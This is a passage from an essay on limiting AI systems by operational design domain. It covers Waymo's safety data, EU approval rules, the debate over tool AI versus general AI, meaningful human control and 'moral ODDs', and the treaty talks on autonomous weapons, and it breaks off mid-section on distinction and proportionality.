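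Narrow limits also reduce benefits. In the study that matched the hours, 189 of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, or 53%, would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am. If a regulator had confined the cars to daylight, like the hospital shuttle, they would have avoided at least 189 fewer crashes. A limit that keeps cars off freeways can even push traffic onto more dangerous roads, because city streets usually have more crashes per mile. If a trip is 10 miles by freeway or 12 by city streets, and Waymo's street rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the freeway is safer unless Waymo's rate there is above 0.80. Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles to publish that comparison.

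Waymo also cites a RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), which modelled American road deaths over several decades. In most of its scenarios, allowing automated cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The best reply is that somebody first has to establish that the cars are 10% safer. Nobody knew how well they would drive at night until they tried it, and a bounded trial puts fewer people at risk while testing this. That justifies starting with a small domain, but not keeping it small once the results are good.

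Boundaries also create handovers. If a driverless lorry may use only motorways, a person has to take over where the town streets begin. Designers can reduce the danger of a handover by putting the boundary where the vehicle would stop anyway, such as a depot beside the motorway. This doesn't help when a Level 3 car has to return control to its driver because of fog, which the car can meet while moving.

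Several systems can each stay within their limits and still do harm together. On 6 May 2010, American share indexes that were already falling dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Interactions between automated cars are still rare, so past records are a poor guide to them. If vehicles meet at random, one meeting in 10,000 is between two automated cars when such cars make up 1% of traffic, and nine in 100 are when they make up 30%.

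Unconfined systems would interact too, so interaction is mainly an objection to certifying systems one at a time. After 2010, American exchanges added limits for the market as a whole, including automatic pauses in trading when a share's price moves too far. A city could similarly cap the number of driverless cars in one district, or require their operators to test together how their cars handle a blackout.

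The hardest objection is that a system with more general competence may be safer when something unexpected happens. A car that understood why people put out cones could handle an arrangement it had never encountered, while one that had learned only a fixed route might have no useful response. This is a good argument for broad training, but a permit can be much narrower than the training, as EASA's guidance already allows.

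Some makers prefer to use less machine learning. Popa (2026) reports in *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test* that the Belgian company Aidoptation won the EU's first permit to test a Level 4 car on motorways, at 120 km/h, using deterministic models in place of AI. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can reproduce its mistakes. It can still be wrong in situations its designers did not foresee, and a test permit does not show which approach handles those situations better.

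### Eriksson's "laboratory"

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) studies the European Commission's 2022 regulation and argues that European type approval limits the uncertainty about automated driving without ever resolving it. Older vehicle rules relied on inspection and laboratory tests, which can't fully verify how an automated driving system will behave in real conditions.

Eriksson treats this as a problem of opacity. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why outsiders can't understand an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the skill to read code, and machine learning works at a scale and complexity that even experts can't follow. Eriksson adds a fourth reason, that behaviour also emerges from interactions in an open, physical environment. Even an inspector who had a complete copy of the shuttle's software and could read it couldn't work out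 everything the shuttle would do in the hospital square when a cyclist and a delivery van both hesitate.

In Eriksson's account, the regulation changes vehicle approval in three ways. Operational design domains (ODDs) limit the scope of automated driving. Scenario tests evaluate the behaviour of the whole system, whereas older tests examined the mechanisms of particular components. Road tests and surveillance after sale remove the line between testing a vehicle and using it. The public thus become subjects of a real-world experiment in a "continuously extended laboratory". Uncertainty continues after approval because authorities and makers keep adjusting the rules and the technology while the vehicles are on the market.

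Much of the regulation fits this description. The authority re-examines only a sample of the maker's evidence, accepts the remaining risk and then waits for incident reports. Someone crossing the hospital square has agreed to none of this, and can leave the experiment only by avoiding the square. Ryghaug et al. draw on research about experiments outside the laboratory in their study of autonomous vehicles. Some of that research sets conditions for running such experiments responsibly. Ibo van de Poel (2016) proposed, among other conditions, that a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment and that the people exposed should be able to influence or stop it.

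Defenders of the European approach can reply that societies govern many technologies by approving them and then monitoring them in use. A drug trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, came onto the American market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Yet few people conclude that regulators should keep every drug off the market until no uncertainty remains. For vehicles, IAMTS's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles During their Operational Lifetime* (2023) covers checks throughout their years of use as well as at approval.

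The comparison with medicine is only partly reassuring. Patients choose to take a drug and hope to benefit from it, while pedestrians face a risk because someone else chose the taxi. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk. But human drivers expose pedestrians to risk without asking them as well, and learner drivers practise on public roads. The experiment has apparently been good for pedestrians in Waymo's areas, with seven injury crashes involving them where human drivers would have had 93, though nobody could have promised them that at the start.

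Monitoring is a good answer to Eriksson only if people outside the company and the authority can see the results. The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised "Full Self-Driving" system in spring 2026 and has promoted it to the rest of the EU. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reported in August that regulators were withholding the safety data. Avenoso had warned in March that Europe's arrangements for transparency and investigation had not kept pace with vehicle software. Both pieces concern assisted driving, in which a person still supervises, but the public would need at least as much information about driverless cars. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, as TechSpot notes, so outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company chooses to publish its mileage.

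### Narrow tools or general systems?

All the limits discussed so far restrict where a system may act, even if it is capable of more. Some people want to restrict capability too, by not building highly general AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), argues for "tool AI", defined as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He thinks such tools could provide almost everything people hope for from AI, including fewer road deaths. Waymo's record supports his claim about driving.

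Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants governments to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence. Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that a system lacking one of them is much easier to control. One proposal is strict liability for systems that combine all three, with exemptions for narrow or weak ones. This would give developers a financial reason to keep their systems within a domain, without an authority having to approve every use.

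Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a middle way, in which many specialised services, each with a bounded task, together do what people expect from one general system. A service that designs circuits, for example, needs no plans for the world outside circuit design. But the objection about interactions applies fully here, because the general ability would come from combinations of services that nobody had certified.

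People who build general AI systems often see generality as the goal. OpenAI's charter (2018) aims at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and commits the company to making them benefit everyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a tool for analysing data would not be enough to speed up medicine. He wants a "virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including designing and running experiments. If each specialised tool had to wait for a person to choose the next step, those people would limit how fast the research could go.

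Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) adds that restraint may not last. A system that can act and choose what to learn from will tend to outperform one that only gives advice, so a company that sells only advisory systems risks losing customers to one that sells agents. This is a prediction about competition and doesn't show that the more general system is safe. If it is right, voluntary confinement will fail in the markets where general systems are most profitable, and Aguirre's liability rule would have to cost companies more than they gain from selling such systems.

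The two sides disagree less about cars than these quotations suggest. Tegmark counts automated driving as a tool, and a city could let a very general system drive on the same streets under the same permit. They disagree about systems that must move between tasks to be useful. A driving permit that excludes snow is still useful, but Amodei's virtual biologist would lose much of its value if it could design experiments and not run them.

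### Evidence and the sharing of risk

More evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can measure whether broadly trained systems handle surprises better than narrow ones, and whether fleets get in each other's way as their numbers grow. An authority can retest a system to find out whether its maker trimmed the domain to fit the test results. Even the dispute between Tegmark and Amodei is partly factual, since it concerns whether specialised tools can match a general system in science, though building the general system to find out may be expensive.

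Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence. Suppose two officials in Miami both accept Jang's prediction, despite its faults. One plans for the middle of the range, 0.7 crashes per million miles, and allows the cars. The other plans for the top, 11.3, and asks for a small trial first. They disagree about who should bear the risk of a wrong estimate, the people the cars might injure or those human drivers will injure in the meantime.

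Eriksson's argument contains a claim of each kind. Hardly anyone disputes that type approval leaves some uncertainty. Whether it is acceptable to resolve that uncertainty on public roads depends on what people are owed when others expose them to risk, and a low crash rate is only part of the answer. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) stress that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need shared notions of "safety" and "risk". A regulator who takes safety to mean fewer total injuries and a parent who takes it to mean no new danger outside the school can draw opposite conclusions from the same 82% figure.

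Learning from deployment also puts more risk on some places than others. Suppose a fleet causes ten extra injuries in the first city it enters, and what its engineers learn there prevents 100 injuries in later cities. Far fewer people are hurt overall, but the first city is worse off. That city could ask for the right to suspend the service, and for the company to compensate anyone its cars injure, without requiring them to prove fault. Compensation would not prevent the injuries, but the company would bear more of their cost.

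## Can moral judgement be confined by limiting the setting?

Suppose a passenger on the hospital shuttle collapses halfway along the route. The street, the weather and the speed are within the shuttle's ODD. If the passenger has fainted, it may be best to skip the remaining stops and drive on to the hospital, which is 3.6 minutes away at full speed. If the passenger's heart has stopped, it may be better to stop immediately beside a shop with a defibrillator. The maker can't avoid this choice by excluding sick passengers, because the shuttle is meant for them.

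On another trip, an ambulance comes up behind the shuttle at a red light, and the shuttle can let it through only by rolling over the stop line. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires a driverless vehicle to respond appropriately to emergency vehicles and to comply with local traffic rules. The shuttle can't easily do both unless local traffic law makes an exception for this case, as it may in some countries.

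Limiting the setting makes such choices rarer and less dangerous for the shuttle, which is slow and follows one route. It helps much less with a tool that scores job applicants, because the tool's task is already narrow and every score involves a morally loaded choice about someone. Restricting the tool to one kind of job in one office would reduce the number of applicants, but scoring each one would still involve the same choice.

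### Meaningful human control

One response is meaningful human control, which aims to keep people responsible for moral choices wherever they arise. The idea began in the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential definition with two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

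As *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains, the definition builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of responsibility. In their theory, people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child is in control even on a street where no child appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a whole system of people and machines, so someone can have meaningful control without touching the steering wheel.

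Tracking is stricter than it may sound. Suppose the shuttle slows down outside a school at 8 am every day, including during the holidays. It is tracking the time of day rather than the children, so it won't slow down when they leave early on the last day of term.

A system can also meet one condition without the other. A shuttle trained on recordings of careful drivers might give frail pedestrians extra time to cross without anyone at the company knowing. Its behaviour fits the right reasons, but nobody understood and chose it. If the maker instead knowingly sells software that hurries frail pedestrians, responsibility is easy to trace, but the behaviour is wrong. A system that meets both conditions can still be unethical, because the people whose reasons it tracks may have bad reasons.

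### The moral operational design domain

In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make this theory usable for engineers by proposing four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. The first is an explicit moral operational design domain (moral ODD), which describes the morally loaded situations in which the system may and may not operate.

An ordinary ODD covers what a system *can* do, and a moral ODD adds what it *ought* to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate this with a hammer, which can drive a nail or injure a person but ought to be used only for the nail. Common sense is enough to set that limit, and the user is clearly responsible. The limits of a hiring tool and the person responsible for it are less obvious, so the designers have to write them down.

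The designers first model the setting, including the people in it and their relationships. They then look for the moral reasons at stake, using published cases, interviews and workshops. For an automated car, these might include preventing crashes, saving time and giving older people more independence. For a hiring tool, the employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while the applicants want control over how they present themselves. These reasons can conflict, so the designers need to hear from both groups.

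Finally, the designers build in constraints. They can enforce limits on place with a geofence. They can enforce limits on behaviour with "envelope protection", a method borrowed from aircraft, where the flight computer blocks commands that would exceed safe limits. Moral limits are the hardest to enforce. A designer might set a statistical limit on outcomes, such as a maximum difference between the pass rates of two groups of applicants, but this limit may not hold in real use.

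A moral ODD for the shuttle and a hiring tool might include these entries, which are invented:

| Situation | What the system does itself | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian hesitates at a crossing | Waits | Nothing |
| A passenger collapses | Slows down and calls the control room | Whether to stop or drive on to the hospital |
| An ambulance needs to pass | Pulls aside where traffic law allows | Whether to cross the stop line |
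| An applicant has not listed a required licence | Marks the licence as missing | Whether to reject the applicant |
| An applicant looks bored in a video interview | Nothing, because it may not score expressions | Whether the applicant is suitable |

The last row would rule out the main function of the hiring tool that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use as their example. The tool scores recorded interviews by linking facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as creativity. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. Neither the applicant nor the employer gets an explanation of the score. A team drawing up a moral ODD for this tool might reasonably conclude that nobody should use it, and the proposal allows for that conclusion.

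A technical ODD has definite limits, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the edges of a moral ODD to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and many of the relevant features have no unit of measurement. They want people, not the AI, to decide when the system should depart from its moral ODD. They also treat compliance as something to discuss in context rather than a simple pass or fail. This is probably realistic, but an authority then can't test a moral ODD the way it would test a limit on rainfall.

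### Attempts to apply it

Some later work tries to find out which reasons a vehicle should track. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated driving and showed them a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half the speed the car would otherwise travel. The passenger has an important meeting and the opposite lane is empty, but a solid double line forbids crossing into it. If the car would otherwise travel at 50 km/h, the passenger loses 72 seconds for each kilometre behind the cyclist.

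The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons, including safety, comfort, risk reduction and local driving customs. Suryana and colleagues used them to propose a framework that puts safety first and lets a vehicle depart from traffic law when strict compliance would undermine important values. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) then addresses how to check whether the path a vehicle chooses fits the reasons of the people it affects.

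*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest successor to the moral ODD, a "value-aligned" ODD that lists the goals a vehicle may trade against one another, the conditions in which it may do so, and who takes over when those conditions end. In the paper's example, a car on a motorway may balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20% longer, which allows 12 extra minutes on an hour-long trip. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that the trip will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do.

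This is much more precise than the original proposal, but the example involves mild values that a car can measure. Rakow and colleagues leave open what it means for a vehicle to uphold a value in general. They suggest approximations, such as a rule that environmental concerns come before efficiency for more than half the distance. A car could satisfy that rule by saving fuel wherever doing so adds no travel time and ignoring the environment everywhere else.

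In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to make the theory usable in any field. The framework classifies people by their distance from the machine. A user or remote supervisor is "proximal", while designers, regulators and society are "distal". Under the framework, a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis, for example, would settle who is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis, require a doctor to approve it before treatment, and alert the doctor when the AI's confidence is low.

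The framework is useful for finding gaps in a chain of responsibility, but it helps much less with tracking, which Calvert describes as harder to capture. Someone still has to define and validate the reasons each system should track. A hospital could complete Calvert's diagram and still not know whether the AI should mention an uncertain cancer finding to a patient who has asked not to hear about uncertain results.

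### Deciding in advance

Legislators can settle some moral choices in advance. In 2017, a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving considered crashes in which a car must endanger one person or another. It concluded that such choices depend too much on the situation for anyone to standardise them or program them in an ethically unquestionable way. But it proposed a firm rule against distinguishing between possible victims by personal features such as age or sex. Germany put a similar rule into its traffic law in 2021.

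The European Commission's 2022 regulation applies the same idea to type approval. When there is "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the system must not weight people by personal characteristics or give less priority to protecting people outside the vehicle than those inside. The Commission's March 2026 amendment left both rules unchanged.

The ban on weighting people conflicts with public opinion. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people around the world made about 40 million choices about whom an automated car should spare, and on average they preferred to save the young over the old. A maker may not build that preference into a car sold in the EU, no matter how many customers share it.

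The rule about people outside the vehicle addresses a commercial problem. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, but would rather buy a car that protected its passengers. Without a common rule, a maker that gave pedestrians equal protection could lose customers to one that didn't.

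Both rules leave much undecided, even for a slow shuttle. Suppose a shuttle with eight standing passengers is travelling at 20 km/h when a pedestrian trips into the road 5 m ahead. The shuttle starts to brake a tenth of a second later. If it brakes at 2.4 m/s², the regulation's usual limit for standing passengers, it hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops almost 2 m short but may throw the passengers to the floor. The regulation allows that harder braking may be appropriate in an emergency but does not specify when.

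Suppose, with invented figures, that hard braking gives each of eight passengers a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall, and gentle braking gives the pedestrian a 5 in 10,000 chance of death. If the designer adds up the risks, hard braking is worse, because it causes 8 expected deaths per 10,000 events instead of 5. If the designer minimises the highest risk to any one person, gentle braking is worse. Both methods count every life equally, and neither puts outsiders below passengers. The regulation doesn't specify which to use.

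It is also unclear what counts as weighting someone by a personal characteristic, because the regulation adds that a vehicle's strategy should take account of how vulnerable road users are. A pedestrian is more exposed than someone in a car, so giving pedestrians more room is clearly allowed. But the same impact is also more likely to kill a person of 85 than a person of 25. One way to express the problem is to write the expected loss from a manoeuvre as

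p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_n v_n

where p₁ is the first person's chance of dying and v₁ is the value the software places on that person's life. The regulation plainly requires all the v's to be equal. It is less clear whether the software may use age to estimate the p's. If it may, older people get extra protection because of their age. If it may not, the software has to ignore something that affects who is likely to die. Ciuffo and colleagues' guidance of 2025 doesn't interpret these rules.

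Designers can sometimes avoid the conflict altogether. If every passenger has a seat and a belt, the shuttle can brake hard without throwing anyone. Rakow and colleagues recommend looking for such changes during design, by improving what a vehicle can detect, changing what it can do or relaxing one of its goals. A lower speed also helps. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a driver who must choose between hitting a dog that runs into the road, swerving towards an oncoming car, or leaving the road and perhaps hitting a tree. The shuttle can stop gently from 20 km/h in about 7 m, so it will seldom face that choice. Limiting the setting therefore confines moral judgement in one respect, by reducing the number of situations in which every option harms somebody.

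### Is moral judgement a matter of rules?

Limiting a self-driving car to low speeds can make its mistakes less dangerous, but a hiring tool has no equivalent limit. Its designers have to decide what counts for and against an applicant, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can write this down in advance.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on having principles. The argument starts from the claim that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that someone borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but it stops being a reason when the borrower learns that the friend stole the book from a library.

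A similar problem arises in hiring. A three-year gap in employment may be a reason to doubt that a programmer's skills are current. But if an applicant for a care home job spent those years nursing a parent, the gap counts in the applicant's favour. A tool that gives every gap the same weight, positive or negative, will misjudge one of these applicants.

The natural reply is to add an exception. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in 2006 that a principle can allow for facts that count differently in different cases, as long as it includes the conditions that make the difference. The tool could count a gap against applicants unless they spent it on work relevant to the job. The borrower's principle could be to return borrowed things to their rightful owners. So Dancy's examples show that relying on simple lists of good and bad features will lead to mistakes, but they don't prove that there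 are no true moral principles.

John McDowell's objection in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) is harder to answer in this way. He argues that however carefully someone writes a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. A kind person can recognise what kindness requires in a new situation without a formula that would have produced the answer. Adding an exception for one unexpected case doesn't prevent others. Someone also has to interpret the exception, for instance by deciding whether three years of nursing a parent is "relevant" to managing a care home's accounts.

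This is a serious problem for a written moral ODD, but a machine might still make good moral choices. A neural network learns from examples and doesn't need a written code. It might agree with thoughtful people about employment gaps more often than any list of rules would. But an authority certifying the network would have no written boundary to test it against. The authority could only compare the network's choices with people's choices in a sample of cases, and people might still disagree about which new cases resembled the sample.

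Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue that better imitation wouldn't be enough. They were writing about weapons, but their argument applies more generally. They first claim that if moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, it needs abilities that robots can't have, such as moral imagination or perceiving a fact *as* a moral consideration. They then argue that even if a machine always made the same choices as a good person, its choices would be deficient in one respect, because it wouldn't make them for the right reasons. For example, it might stop for a pedestrian, but not *because* that person's life matters.

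Whether a system acts for the right reasons matters more in some situations than in others. Someone crossing the road mainly wants the shuttle to stop, and would hardly prefer a well-meaning driver who stopped less reliably. A rejected job applicant may have a stronger complaint, because an employer arguably owes it to applicants to consider what they have done and why it might matter, and a correct score doesn't do that. Defenders of meaningful human control can answer that the right reasons need only be held by the people responsible, such as designers who made the shuttle stop because they care about pedestrians. This answer works best for choices the designers foresaw, and is much less convincing for a judgement about an applicant whose circumstances none of them had imagined.

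### Limits on human judgement

People also work within limits on their moral judgement. A nurse who sorts emergency patients by urgency is supposed to ignore whether they are kind or rich. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls such a rule an "exclusionary reason", meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A bus company may tell its drivers to call the control room when a passenger falls ill, rather than choose a hospital themselves. Such rules make decisions more predictable and fair, but they also lead to some worse decisions in unusual cases. A moral ODD could have the same effects on a machine's decisions.

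Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen make a related distinction in *Moral Machines* (2009). A system has *operational morality* when its designers and users have made the moral choices for it. For example, a childproof safety catch on a gun prevents some harm without detecting anything morally important. A system has *functional morality* when it can itself assess and respond to some morally significant features of a situation. The shuttle's 20 km/h limit is an example of operational morality. Software that recognised a collapsed passenger and chose between the hospital and the defibrillator would need functional morality.

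A moral ODD is largely an attempt to keep a system within operational morality. This approach seems right for a slow shuttle whose designers can study every metre of its route. It becomes harder as a system does more in a more open setting, because designers can only make the choices they foresee in advance.

The comparison with human roles also has a limit. We expect a bus driver to follow the rule about calling the control room, but also to recognise the rare case when following it would be absurd. If the radio is dead and the hospital is around the corner, a good driver goes there, while a machine that only applies the rule keeps waiting for an answer. The maker can add a rule for dead radios, but people rely on drivers to cope with emergencies that the company's rules don't cover.

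### Three tests for a moral ODD

A technical ODD works best when the system can sense each condition, the ODD lists the conditions that matter, and crossing a limit means the same thing every time. We can test a moral ODD against the same three criteria.

**Can the system sense what matters?** A camera can detect someone on the shuttle's floor but can't reliably tell whether that person has fainted, is drunk or has dropped a ring. The designers can partly avoid this problem by making the shuttle call the control room whenever someone stays on the floor for ten seconds. Like the shuttle's temperature limit, this rule uses something measurable as a substitute for what matters, and it will produce some unnecessary calls. In hiring, one rejection rarely shows discrimination, which may appear only when someone compares the results for many applicants.

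Better sensing can also create a moral problem. A car that recognises children can prepare for one to run into the road, which is a good reason to build the detector. But the detector would also let a maker give children's lives extra weight in a crash, which the EU forbids. An inspector may not be able to tell from the car's behaviour how the software uses the detector, because the car keeps further away from children in both cases.

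Designers can make a good start on listing what matters. The 13 categories that Suryana and colleagues found would remind most teams of something they had overlooked. Designers can then use complaints to add to the list. Rakow and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who feels intimidated by a passing vehicle. The cause may remain unclear if the vehicle recorded only its speed and distance, but if the designers add road conditions to the log, they may discover that the vehicle was splashing people.

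The cyclist knows what happened and can complain, but an applicant who never sees the score can't report that the hiring tool misread a career break. The tool's designers may therefore go for years without learning that their list is too short. They could improve the list by giving applicants an explanation and a way to appeal.

An item in a moral ODD may not count the same way in every case, even when the item is traffic law, which is about as clear as a social rule can be. Several of Suryana and colleagues' experts treated compliance as a strict baseline, but one thought a car should sometimes break the law for safety or fairness. That expert would let a car exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous, but wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. These views are consistent, but they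 treat other drivers' behaviour as a reason to depart from the law only in the first case. A moral ODD would have to include the explanation for that difference as well as the item, and the explanation depends on an estimate of danger in each place.

The shuttle does reasonably well on these tests because its route is short, its speed is low and most of its choices concern physical harm. The hiring tool does badly on all of them, although its task is narrower. How well a moral ODD works therefore depends less on the size of the setting than on whether the same few moral features recur in it.

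### Referring hard cases to a person

Since no list will cover every case, most of these proposals rely on a person to handle the rest. This works if there is enough time. The shuttle takes about 2.3 seconds to brake gently to a stop from 20 km/h, which is far too little time for someone in a control room to look at the scene and choose between the pedestrian and the passengers, so the designers have to make that choice in advance. In the case of the collapsed passenger, there is perhaps a minute to decide. If the shuttle's safety plan relies on a remote operator, the European Commission's regulation requires a way for passengers to call that operator, cameras showing the vehicle's interior and surroundings, and doors that the operator can open. The operator can then ask the other passengers whether the person is breathing.

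The operator also needs enough power to act on the decision. One of the four properties listed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Under the regulation, a remote operator may not drive the shuttle but may confirm a manoeuvre that the software proposes while the shuttle is stationary. In the ambulance example, if the designers never gave the software the option of crossing the stop line at the red light, it won't propose that, and the operator may be able to do little except watch the ambulance wait. It would then be unfair to hold the operator responsible for the delay.

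Time is less of a problem in hiring, but the number of cases is a greater one. If 2,000 people apply and a person spends five minutes on each application, the work takes 167 hours, most of which the employer bought the tool to avoid. The employer could have the tool refer only the difficult cases, but recognising those cases itself takes moral judgement. A tool that has learned to count employment gaps against people may treat the applicant who nursed a parent as an easy rejection.

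McDowell's objection still applies here. A moral ODD can assign known kinds of choices to the right people, but a system can't refer an exception it doesn't recognise. Dancy's objection applies in a weaker form, as a warning against fixed weights in tasks where the same fact often counts for an action in one case and against it in another. The argument from right reasons still counts against such systems, but good results can outweigh it, probably quite easily for braking and less easily for decisions in which people are owed someone's consideration.

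When the shuttle's software misses an exception, people can often make up for it. Passengers can shout, call the operator or ask the shuttle to stop. In hiring, the employer may see only the applicants who passed, though it could read a random sample of the others. Suppose the tool rejects 1,800 people, 36 of them for reasons that a thoughtful person would consider wrong. If the employer reads 100 of the rejected applications at random, it has about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 36. On average it would find two, and it would then have to search the remaining 1,700 for similar cases.

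## Can limits on target, place and time replace judgement in the use of force?

Weapons are the hardest test of whether limits on a system's setting can replace moral judgement, because nobody can undo a wrongful strike. By contrast, an employer who finds a wrongly rejected application can still interview the applicant.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has studied how such limits could work. The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors compare what they detect with a "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of tank, and a match triggers the attack. The person who activates it therefore doesn't choose exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Mines and some of the guns that protect ships from missiles work this way.

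### The limits on offer

Apart from mines, militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene.

The ICRC wants a treaty to turn much of this practice into law. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A shorter paper from the ICRC (2026) adds limits on the area, duration, scale and situations of use.

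The words "by nature" exclude many possible targets. A hotel, for example, can become a lawful target while enemy troops are staying in it, but it stops being one when they leave. A warship's status is much more stable, so a judgement about it will probably still be right hours later.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of civilians a weapon encounters. Suppose a weapon mistakes certain tractors for tanks. If r is the number of these tractors that appear per square kilometre per hour, A is the area and T is the time the weapon is active, the expected number of encounters is

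n = r × A × T

If the tractors appear independently of one another, the chance of at least one encounter is 1 − e^(−n). With an invented rate of one tractor per 1,000 square kilometres per hour, the results are:

| Area | Time active | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 km² | 24 hours | 0.24 | 21% |
| 40 km² | 24 hours | 0.96 | 62% |

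A limit on scale, such as a maximum of two strikes, wouldn't change these chances, but it would stop one bad target profile from causing twenty deaths.

American policy leaves more to commanders. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but some supervised systems are exempt, including those that defend crewed ships against sudden attacks. The directive does not ban weapons that target people.

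### What Geneva decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems has written a series of drafts. In its December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text*, the group asks states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks, but leaves the figures to them.

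That draft also restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that this restriction had been dropped by August 2026. The new draft did not ban weapons that target people, but it prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and variable conditions.

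The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that it understated the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) identifies a problem in the report's definition, which covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together". In a military network, one drone may find the target, a distant computer may confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to list the system's parts in advance. It is hard to see how a state could test such a system or limit the area in which it operates.

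In November, the parties met to decide what to do with the report. Most wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to do it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which retells a Guardian article. But the convention works by consensus, and on 21 November the parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on these weapons. The experts have two years to draft it, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

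The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The Guardian emphasises Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russia and the United States. The experts also have yet to settle how the rules will address targeting people. Meanwhile, the general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others.

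### Two judgements, at sea and in port

Two of those laws call for judgement about each attack. Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Under the rule of *proportionality*, even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the attackers expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate.

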